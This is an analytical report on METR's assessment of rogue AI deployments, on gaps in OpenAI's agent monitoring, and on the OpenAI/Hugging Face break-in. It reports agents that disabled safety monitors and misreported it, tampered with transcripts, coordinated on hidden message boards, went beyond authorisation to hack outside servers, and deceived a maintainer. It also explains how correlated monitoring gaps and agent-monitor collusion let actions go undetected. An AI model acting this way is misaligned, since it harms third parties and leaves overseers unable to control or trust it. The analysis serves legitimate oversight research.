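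OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. In one test, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered a history question correctly, but the question tested memory more than reasoning. The danger may therefore be largely limited to misbehaviour that Astra can carry out without a chain of thought. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, although this comparison is harder to trust when a model's reasoning is less readable.

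Losing the reasoning would also make rogue deployments less hard to detect than subtle sabotage, because an agent has to act to start other agents, while one that deliberately does poor research may just look incompetent. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw actions did much better than those that saw only reasoning, and Astra hardly ever evaded a sensitive monitor that saw both. It did so at least once, when it followed step-by-step guidance to start a model outside the monitoring in a mock-up of OpenAI's systems.

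### How small chances of detection add up

According to 80,000 Hours, David Rein, the researcher at Anthropic, thought the company's monitoring was not likely to catch any particular rogue action. But because an agent needs many actions to achieve much, he expected it to be caught within a few days, or weeks at most.

An invented example shows how this can be true. Suppose each suspicious action has a 5% chance of detection, independently of the others. The chance that a company notices at least one of n actions is then

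1 − 0.95ⁿ

A weak monitor would have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 60 suspicious actions, but only a 40% chance if there were ten. An agent that needed just ten to start a small rogue deployment would therefore get that far unnoticed more often than not. The same monitor could still be good protection against a rogue deployment that has to keep operating.

Real actions are not independent, because a gap in monitoring tends to hide many of them together. Suppose that a quarter of agents work where no monitor looks, and that each suspicious action by the others has a 6.7% chance of detection. The average chance per action is still 5%, but the results are different:

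| Suspicious actions | Chance of detection if actions are independent | Chance of detection if a quarter of agents are out of view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 20 | 64% | 56% |
| 60 | 95% | 74% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 75% |

In the last column, the chance of detection never exceeds 75%, however long the agents continue. A monitor that wrongly clears one action because of the agent's explanation will probably also clear similar actions explained the same way, so sixty of them may provide only a few independent chances of detection.

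Some of the dependence helps the company. A single flag can prompt an investigator to read everything the agent has done, including actions the monitor did not flag. Rein expected a company that caught an agent to find and reverse most of the damage. A computing job that the agent monitor misses may also show up in other records, such as the cloud bill. How much an agent could do undetected therefore depends less on the average detection rate than on whether all the monitors and records miss the same actions.

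### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research looked for such blind spots at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They estimated that only 75 to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. They also found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored, according to CNA. Such a flaw might let an agent take dozens of actions without becoming more likely to be caught.

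Diario TI reports that OpenAI may have left unreviewed about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have monitored between May and July.

These figures look much worse than the one OpenAI gave in March, during the period of METR's risk study. OpenAI said then that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic was outside its monitoring, according to IT Brief Australia. The two estimates cover different months and probably different agents, so the March figure may have been accurate for what it counted. But the difference is a good reason to be cautious about companies' descriptions of their own monitoring, which METR had to rely on heavily in the spring. OpenAI also admitted in March that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in real use, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports.

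OpenAI replied that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

The expanded system, which OpenAI described on 29 October, has four layers. The first uses probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, without relying on its written reasoning. Next, one model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, another investigates anything suspicious, and an automated check decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI skips the probes for internal Codex traffic and sends all of it to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This gives employees' agents fuller coverage, but the reviewing model has to rely on what they write and do.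 When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in through the new system, it raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring was not running during the real incident.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during ordinary coding work. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed alerts to the security team because it interpreted an earlier instruction not to send messages as covering them. In the other case, an Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code and later told the user it had not, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents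 launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI did not put either incident in its most severe category. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is making monitoring harder for models to disable and testing whether they tend to avoid oversight and look for ways to justify it.

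Even if the agents disabled their monitors by mistake, the cases show a weakness in the safeguards. METR had argued in the spring that disabling monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, partly because they were poor at stealth. These later agents did not need stealth because they had permission to change the relevant code, and they changed it in the course of their work. Removing a monitor also makes an agent's later actions harder to see. Still, OpenAI found both cases, and neither agent is known to have exploited the gap in monitoring.

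Stricter permissions would address this more directly than a better monitor. A company could let agents edit most of its code but require a person to approve any change to the monitoring, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for access to model weights. According to Diario TI, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards.

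## Combining the evidence into a verdict and a forecast

A rogue deployment requires means, motive and opportunity. METR therefore had to find all three plausible before concluding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. That conclusion is only as strong as the weakest of the three bodies of evidence, which is probably the evidence on motive. METR also concluded that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. That conclusion needs only the evidence on means, because showing that one element is missing is enough to rule out such a deployment.

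### Four levels of robustness

METR's summaries and Wiblin's account of the study suggest four levels of difficulty, from a user who is not looking closely to a company that has made the shutdown a priority:

| What the rogue deployment must survive | What the agent would need | METR's judgement for February and March 2026 | Evidence that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's casual notice | An employee's permissions, enough computing power to run more agents, and a way to keep them out of the user's sight | Plausible at all four companies | Means, motive and opportunity together |
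| Routine monitoring | Actions that monitors miss or misread, time after time | No separate verdict; at Anthropic, METR's researcher expected detection within days, or weeks at most | Mostly opportunity |
| An active investigation | Transcripts, command histories, cloud records and login details that all fit one innocent story | Beyond the agents, for a deployment of significant scale | Means, especially poor stealth and strategy |
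| A high-priority effort to shut it down | Spare copies and continued access that staff cannot remove faster than the agents replace them | Beyond the agents | Means |

The verdict is least clear on routine monitoring. A monitor could flag a minimal rogue deployment the same afternoon, or the deployment could run for three weeks. The difference matters because, according to Wiblin, an agent might use the time to plant weaknesses that would make later sabotage easier if the company did not find them afterwards.

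At the third level, METR's verdict covers only deployments "of significant scale", so it leaves open whether a smaller one could go undetected in an investigation that would expose a larger one. A single extra agent on one machine might, because it leaves far fewer records than a thousand agents do.

The fourth level is not always harder than the third, because hiding and surviving take different skills. Agents with copies in many places, for example, might be hard to remove even if they are easy to find. METR thought the agents of early 2026 could neither hide nor survive, but later agents might learn either skill first.

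Robustness also measures how long a rogue deployment could last, which is different from how much harm it could do. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* makes a similar distinction about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. The company found strong reassurance against harms that would take a long, reliable and well-hidden effort, but less against harms that could come from a one-off action. METR's verdict is also reassuring about harms that take sustained effort, but offers little reassurance about harm an agent could do in an hour.

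### What the verdict leaves open

"Plausibly" could describe very different probabilities. Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 tasks a week, or 5.2 million a year. If one task in a million led to a small rogue deployment, the company would have about five a year. If one in a billion did, it would have about a 0.5% chance of having even one. Somebody could fairly call a rogue deployment plausible at either rate, but the company would need to plan for one this year only at the higher rate. Means, motive and opportunity can also each be plausible when having all three together is much less so. If each had an even chance of being present, independently of the others, all three would be present only one time in eight.

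The reassuring half of METR's verdict, that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, depends on someone starting one. If routine monitoring misses the agents and nobody questions the bill, the deployment could go undetected.

A case at Anthropic shows how long this can take. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a security test that somebody had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three similar incidents, but the search missed the set that contained this one. Staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The incident was not a rogue deployment, but it went unnoticed throughout METR's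 assessment window, so the model did not have to withstand an investigation in that time. When Anthropic later searched more thoroughly, it covered 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A company that notices a problem may still not investigate it. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of recklessness for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. METR's verdict is therefore most reassuring about a company that searches for problems regularly, without waiting for a warning sign.

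### Incompetence, good motives and strong safeguards

A verdict based on what agents cannot do soon goes out of date, since a company could start using a better model the day after the assessment ends. It is also reliable only if the agents were trying. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform to face less monitoring. Their low scores would then look the same as those of models that lacked the ability.

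METR could in principle have based its reassurance on the models having good motives instead. Anthropic came close to doing this in its February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It argued mainly that the model did not have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful goals that it would pursue consistently across many situations. Anthropic believed this partly because the similar Opus 4.5 had shown no warning signs in wide use, and because it thought its training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. Its tests of Opus 4.6 also found no such goals, and it considered the model very unlikely to be able to hide them. It relied on safeguards for the remaining risk.

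This kind of argument does not automatically weaken as models improve, because a more capable model with good motives is not necessarily more likely to go rogue. But nobody can observe a model's motives directly. Anthropic also warned that the argument would not apply to all its future models, because it depended on experience with a similarly trained predecessor that was not much less capable.

Anthropic considered its case weaker for a model that pursues a harmful goal only in certain situations. Such a model is much closer to what METR had in mind, an agent with no lasting aims that takes computing power because it is stuck on a hard task. Anthropic's verdict that a catastrophe was very unlikely is therefore compatible with METR's verdict that small rogue deployments were plausible.

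Strong safeguards would be a better basis for reassurance than either. If skilled outsiders with inside knowledge repeatedly tried to run unapproved agents and failed, the company could expect to stop any model no better at it than they were. This reassurance would last through several new models, but the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its systems. METR could not offer this reassurance in the spring because its researcher had defeated Anthropic's monitors with modest effort.

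Reassurance about agents' motives and safeguards often depends on the agents being poor at hiding misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the most important claim in the argument. Many of the later claims treat the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it, which is reasonable only if models cannot misbehave in secret. If models became good at hiding misbehaviour, tests that found no bad motives and monitors that raised no alarms would both become much less reassuring at once.

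Anthropic acknowledges that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes. It raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" between the two reports, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

### The forecast and the reasons for it

In the executive summary, METR stated its forecast without a condition. In the passage that Futurism quotes, METR added the condition "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring" and wrote only that the risk "could increase rapidly". A month later, in its progress report, METR again omitted the condition and wrote that more robust rogue deployments "will become substantially more plausible". The fairest reading is that METR was forecasting what agents would be able to do if safeguards did not improve, not predicting that anyone would see a robust rogue deployment.

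METR's main reason for this forecast was that capabilities were advancing rapidly, but it did not expect the change to come from capabilities alone. Secure AI Now quotes METR's warning that the means, motive and opportunity for sustained rogue deployments "could all significantly increase".

On means, the researcher inside Anthropic warned that agents might find it much easier to defeat monitors as models improved. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the study, gave another reason this might happen in *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview after the Hugging Face break-in. She thinks the agents' lack of interest in human overseers may have been due to their situation. They had read that an automated grader would check their work, so they focused on fooling it. The same models can discuss a user's relationships in some depth, so they may already understand people well enough to plan around them. If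 Cotra is right, some of the agents' apparent incompetence was inattention, and different instructions could remove it without new training.

Motive is the hardest of the three to extend to robust rogue deployments, because an agent that takes computing power to finish a task has little use for it afterwards. Cotra suggests how the motive might last. Agents in a test have fixed budgets, but an agent that could start new agents without a budget might have them help many other agents cheat. The new group would still have a purpose after the first agent had finished, and it could recruit newer models as the company trained them. This is speculative, but it explains why agents that care only about their scores might keep a rogue deployment going.

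The opportunity for rogue deployments grows as companies hand more work to agents. In July, Transformer reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) puts the share of Anthropic's internal AI research led by Claude at 26%, up from under 1% in February. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the same Senate hearing that agents now work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies therefore rely on AI monitors, which leaves fewer people to notice when a monitor is wrong.

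METR's warning about collusion is important because a monitor's flag is often what causes a company to start an investigation. If the monitor didn't flag the agent, the agent could pass routine monitoring and avoid investigation without becoming any stealthier. The two models wouldn't need to communicate for this to happen, because a monitor that is a copy of the agent might accept the same excuse that the agent had accepted for itself. A company could not easily tell this from deliberate collusion.

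#### Whether the condition will hold

The main disagreement about METR's conditional forecast is over whether safeguards will stand still. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies invest enough and policy supports this. This view is consistent with METR's forecast, since both sides expect trouble if safeguards don't improve, but the essay offers more hope that they will.

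When Cotra repeated the forecast in the podcast interview, she said that a covert, persistent rogue deployment might already be possible, and that if it was not, it was "quite likely" to become so within six months unless security improved dramatically. She added that the answer depended on each company's security, which she did not have the expertise or visibility to judge fully. Her version is easier to test than the original because it includes a rough deadline and an outcome, though it still does not define "dramatic".

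### What would confirm or refute the forecast

The condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because METR could attribute any period without incidents to better safeguards. An evaluator could address this problem by testing each new model twice in a mock-up of a company's systems, once against the safeguards of March 2026 and once against the current ones. The first test would show whether agents had improved as METR expected, and the second would show whether companies' safeguards had kept up. If a much newer model did no better than its predecessors against the old safeguards, the forecast would be wrong.

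Real events would provide some evidence too. These signs would help at each level:

| Level | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Casual notice | Companies search their computing records and find many agents that no user knew about | Thorough searches at several companies find none |
| Routine monitoring | Rogue deployments, real or planted as a test, run for over a month before a monitor flags them | Monitors flag planted ones within hours, even when a new model has designed them |
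| Active investigation | Investigators who know that something is wrong overlook part of a deployment or believe a falsified record | New models still do little better than guessing at which evasion strategies would work |
| High-priority shutdown | Agents return after staff have removed them, or the company has to rebuild systems to get rid of them | In drills, staff remove every copy quickly and none returns |

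The first row mostly tests METR's verdict, because METR already considered that level plausible in the spring. The month in the second row is longer than METR's researcher expected an agent to last at Anthropic. But slow detection can come from poor monitoring as well as from better agents. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, in the incidents disclosed by early August 2026, companies and testers took at least several days, and sometimes months, to detect the behaviour. Those incidents all happened during security tests, so they show more about how closely people watched the tests than about how well agents could hide in ordinary work.

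Agents' written reasoning could provide an earlier sign. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, identifies two main steps toward a takeover attempt that the Hugging Face agents did not take: treating humans as obstacles to overcome, and aiming to take over fully. The first is the more useful sign here, since an agent can hardly survive an investigation without planning around the investigators.

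The Decoder reports that METR also wants incident investigations to establish whether agents deceived people and whether separate copies colluded. A company could test for collusion by having another developer's model read a sample of the transcripts its own monitor had cleared. If the second model found much more misbehaviour, the company's monitor would have either missed it or deliberately not reported it.

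Planted tests are particularly important at the upper levels, because a successfully hidden rogue deployment looks the same as no rogue deployment. Cotra fears that later and more damaging cases may never become public, especially if agents tamper with the records or stop reasoning in English. A year without a known robust rogue deployment would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast.

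### The missing numbers and METR's own interests

METR gave no probability for its verdict and did not specify how large a "substantial" increase would be. Its defence would be that nobody has a record of past rogue deployments from which to calculate a probability, and a made-up percentage would look more scientific than it was. The companies are no more precise, since Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" has no number attached either. METR again used words rather than numbers in its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which rates the catastrophic risk from the company's July models as low but calls it "plausible" that they had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's staff do sometimes use numbers in public, but these are not always more informative. NPR reports Cotra's impression that the July break-in went more than half the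 way to a complete takeover by AI, but there is no agreed scale for measuring that.

Still, METR could have given a rough range and explained how unsure it was, so that readers could tell whether it meant one chance in three or one in a thousand. It could also measure some of the relevant quantities directly, such as the share of planted rogue deployments that a company catches and how many days that takes. The lack of numbers weakens the forecast more than the verdict, because nobody can tell whether robustness has increased substantially without knowing where it started. Secure AI Now says that agents did not plausibly have the means, motive and opportunity six months before the study, but METR had done no comparable study by then.

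A sceptic might also say that METR has an interest in finding danger. Painter has called it "humanity's preparedness team", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its donors presumably give because they take the risk seriously. A verdict of "not yet, but soon" also suits an organisation that hopes to repeat the exercise and wants the whole industry to adopt it.

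Money is probably not the main problem, since Business Standard reports that METR has had more trouble finding researchers than funds. METR's need for the companies' goodwill and its sense of mission push it in opposite directions, but they do not simply cancel out. Goodwill affects which unflattering facts reach the public, while the sense of mission is more likely to affect how METR interprets those facts and what it expects next. METR's interests are therefore a stronger reason for caution about the forecast than about the test results.

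The better reply is that METR's interest in finding danger would not explain why Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in appearing safe, came to rely on much the same reasoning. By August, Anthropic's case for low risk also began with its models' limited ability to act covertly. The two organisations could still share a mistake, particularly as they exchange information and some of their staff are friends.

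## Checking the forecast against what happened next

METR published its forecast in May 2026, and within two months OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems by themselves from start to finish. (Anthropic later disclosed an earlier intrusion, from January, that its staff had missed.)

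METR expected rogue deployments to become better at surviving a company's efforts to find and remove them. The incident is the best evidence so far on whether METR was right, but it does not test the forecast directly, because OpenAI was not trying to remove anything for most of the incident.

### How isolated agents came to work together

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires an agent to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called the "flag". According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) gives a lower figure of about 10,000, from METR's president, Chris Painter. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents that misbehaved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to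 be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent stuck on an impossible task would search its environment for another way to pass. On 8 July, one agent found it could leave messages in a shared service that supplied agents with software, and it posted a request for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

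The agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for a perfect score. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to trick this scorer, which OpenAI was not using.

One agent with an unusually large budget took over much of the organising. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. When an agent had little budget left, others sometimes recruited it for experiments that would probably ruin its own task but teach the rest something. The agents also sometimes got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and fell into open conflict.

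This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined the attack. They eventually ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

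OpenAI's technical report emphasises the agents' attempts to find solutions online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Painter told the Senate that the hack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents could already produce the flags when they attacked.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, though some refused and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

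### Tampering with the records

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in altering parts of them, so the record no longer matched what the agent had run. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones, which would be hard to spot.

In every case METR saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and no agent mentioned fooling people. The agents also made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, which often described the deception plainly, so anyone reading them at the time would have seen what was going on.

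OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. If they do, OpenAI has a more trustworthy record than the one it gave METR. Otherwise, agents had begun to corrupt the evidence that a company would use to investigate them. The two published accounts don't establish which is true, and the answer to METR's question about survival depends partly on it.

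### What was switched off, and how OpenAI found out

OpenAI had disabled the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that customers' models receive and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations.

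The missing instructions may have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and agent software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An easy safeguard might therefore have prevented most of the misbehaviour, although a single determined agent could still have started a message board for others to find.

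Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

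Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

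These are the main points at which somebody intervened, according to OpenAI and METR:

| Date | Intervention | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI investigates an alert but lets the evaluation continue | Heavy agent traffic brings down the shared service on 4 July |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials, switches to a clean copy and restarts its evaluations | New agents set up another message board on 8 July |
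| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | The attack there ends, but agents keep working against OpenAI's own systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the evaluation, removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disables 311 stores used for messages | OpenAI describes no return by these agents |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | Staff find one overlooked version on 29 July |

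The table omits the biggest interruption because nobody seems to have intended it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know which. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut it down.

### Whether this was a rogue deployment

METR's definition covers agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI's researchers launched these agents, knew that the evaluation was running and could have ended it at any time, but they had not permitted the message board, the internet access or the attack. Whether this was a rogue deployment therefore depends on whether permission to run an agent still applies after the agent abandons its task.

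The term "rogue deployment" probably shouldn't cover every agent that cheats, because the danger METR had in mind is agents running where nobody has put them. The incident came close to that in one respect, when agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers without human approval. But the program only relayed and carried out the agents' commands, and didn't run a model of its own.

"Without human knowledge" is also hard to apply. Some OpenAI staff knew about a message board in May, and others identified one in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. METR's definition would work better if it specified whose knowledge counts, and the sensible choice is the people who could shut the agents down.

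The second message board ran from 8 July until OpenAI dismantled it on 20 July. Unauthorised communication went on for about ten weeks in total, starting on 12 May, when an agent left the first note for others. The research model's training overlapped with the first board, so wiping the messages did not remove whatever the model had learned about looking for such a channel.

Ending the evaluation on 27 June would have stopped the agents then running, and no agent had done anything that would have prevented this. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, responders would probably have paused the evaluation in June if the alert had received the top rating.

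### What the investigation could not establish

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events up to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the week before that date. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigation covered only that week. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board in that time.

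The excluded days matter more for METR's forecast than the missing 10%. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model, in a separate evaluation, found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used it to regain the administrator access the earlier agents had held. The model they ran on came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next public model. This is the closest the incident came to surviving across generations of agents, and only OpenAI has published an account of it. METR did not see that account before publication and did not check it.

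The investigation also left out activity elsewhere on the internet. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. Reuters reported that agents had used more than ten other sites. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the outside investigation incomplete, and these discoveries support that description. OpenAI cannot wipe other people's websites, so notes left there could outlast any shutdown and help later agents that find them.

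### Incidents elsewhere

Britain's AISI also had an incident, from 25 to 28 July, while testing how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could hack. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly maintained software project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

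None of these agents escaped. According to CyberScoop, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. AISI's staff had started the agents and knew they were running, so this was not a rogue deployment either. Cutting the internet connection would have stopped them. The activity lasted up to four days and did no known harm.

The attempt to deceive a person makes this incident important despite its small size. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI said it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting. The Hugging Face agents had tried to fool a scoring program, and Christiano listed treating humans as obstacles among the steps they had not taken. AISI's agent came closer to doing so. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI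 was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how much it still believed it was in a fictional scenario. An agent that thinks it is playing a game may deceive more freely, though that belief would not have made the maintainer any safer.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off and had entered outside organisations' systems. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating. People had started these tests too, although one intrusion in January went unnoticed until August. A working barrier between the tests and the internet would have prevented the intrusions.

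By 10 September, Meta had also reported a breach by its agents, according to Reuters. So at least three of the four companies in METR's study had disclosed agents getting into systems they had no permission to use. Most of the well-documented cases come from tests of hacking ability, in which a company tells the agent to attack something and removes the safeguards that would stop it, so they are a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary office work. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had, which suggests that the tendency was not fading, at least at OpenAI.

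### What had grown since the spring

The Hugging Face incident was far larger than any of the 44 incidents METR collected, but OpenAI created that scale, not the agents. It launched the agents all at once, gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days and connected them to the same service. A company that ran ten agents at a time would not have had 1,200 of them on a message board, however capable they were. Having more agents also did not make the group much harder to shut down, because they depended on runs that OpenAI controlled, and one decision could stop every agent in a single evaluation.

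Cooperation between agents had grown in a more worrying way. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, because agents shared discoveries and some accepted failure to benefit the rest. OpenAI attributes this behaviour partly to its training, which rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. During training, agents then began to improvise their own channels, and their more serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to one another, became more common as training went on.

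The agents also worked much harder at concealment than those METR had seen in the spring, which had given incoherent excuses. They tested and improved ways to alter records, then shared the results. But they did this on a message board that kept over a million entries of evidence, and they left their reasoning readable.

The evidence on surviving a shutdown is much weaker. When OpenAI staff deliberately tried to stop the agents, they seem to have succeeded within about a day. In July, agents came back after OpenAI had cleared the service, and OpenAI later had to rebuild a compromised group of machines. These events resemble two of the signs that would support METR's forecast, but the people who first cleared the service were repairing it and did not know they were removing agents, and OpenAI itself launched the agents that returned.

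The agents also didn't put up much resistance. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the message board that the credential no longer worked. Neither had prepared another way in, which an agent trying to keep its access would have done.

The reuse of old material on 19 July points the other way. What earlier agents had left behind was enough for those agents, so none of the earlier ones needed to be still running. If later agents can pick up where earlier ones stopped, a company that kills every process may not have ended the problem, and removing what the agents left behind becomes as important as shutting them down. METR's spring verdict was about deployments that keep running and did not really deal with this form of survival.

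### Cotra's six months

The investigation alarmed Ajeya Cotra more than she had expected. She compared the incident with the typical cheating of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. She argued that another jump of the same size could give agents a reason to try very hard to maintain a covert deployment inside an AI company. She thought agents would likely be able to establish one within six months, by the end of February 2027.

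She forecast an ability, so a winter without incidents would not prove her wrong. Her argument has to rest on the trend and on her proposed mechanism, in which a hidden group recruits each new model as the company trains it. The events of 19 July offer some support for the mechanism, because agents running on a newer model inherited their predecessors' access. But those agents found the access while working on their own test, and OpenAI does not describe anyone recruiting them.

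The evidence supports Cotra's forecast better on concealment, since AISI's agent showed that a model will sometimes try to deceive a person as well as a scorer. But its first attempt failed against a volunteer doing a routine review, and it would be much harder to spend weeks deceiving a security team that already suspected something. The known incidents make Cotra's forecast plausible but give little support for the six-month deadline.

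### The missing precautions

Security practitioners mostly thought OpenAI had neglected its defences. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had given indirect internet access to an agent built for attack. AI as Normal Technology reports that much of the technology industry outside AI likewise blamed ineptitude and negligence.

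The timeline supports them on most points. Agents that were meant to be isolated shared one service and one set of credentials, the monitors were off, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had given themselves administrator access. In OpenAI's defence, the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Security engineers would reply that they plan for unknown flaws by ensuring that no single flaw is enough to let an agent out, which OpenAI's report now recommends.

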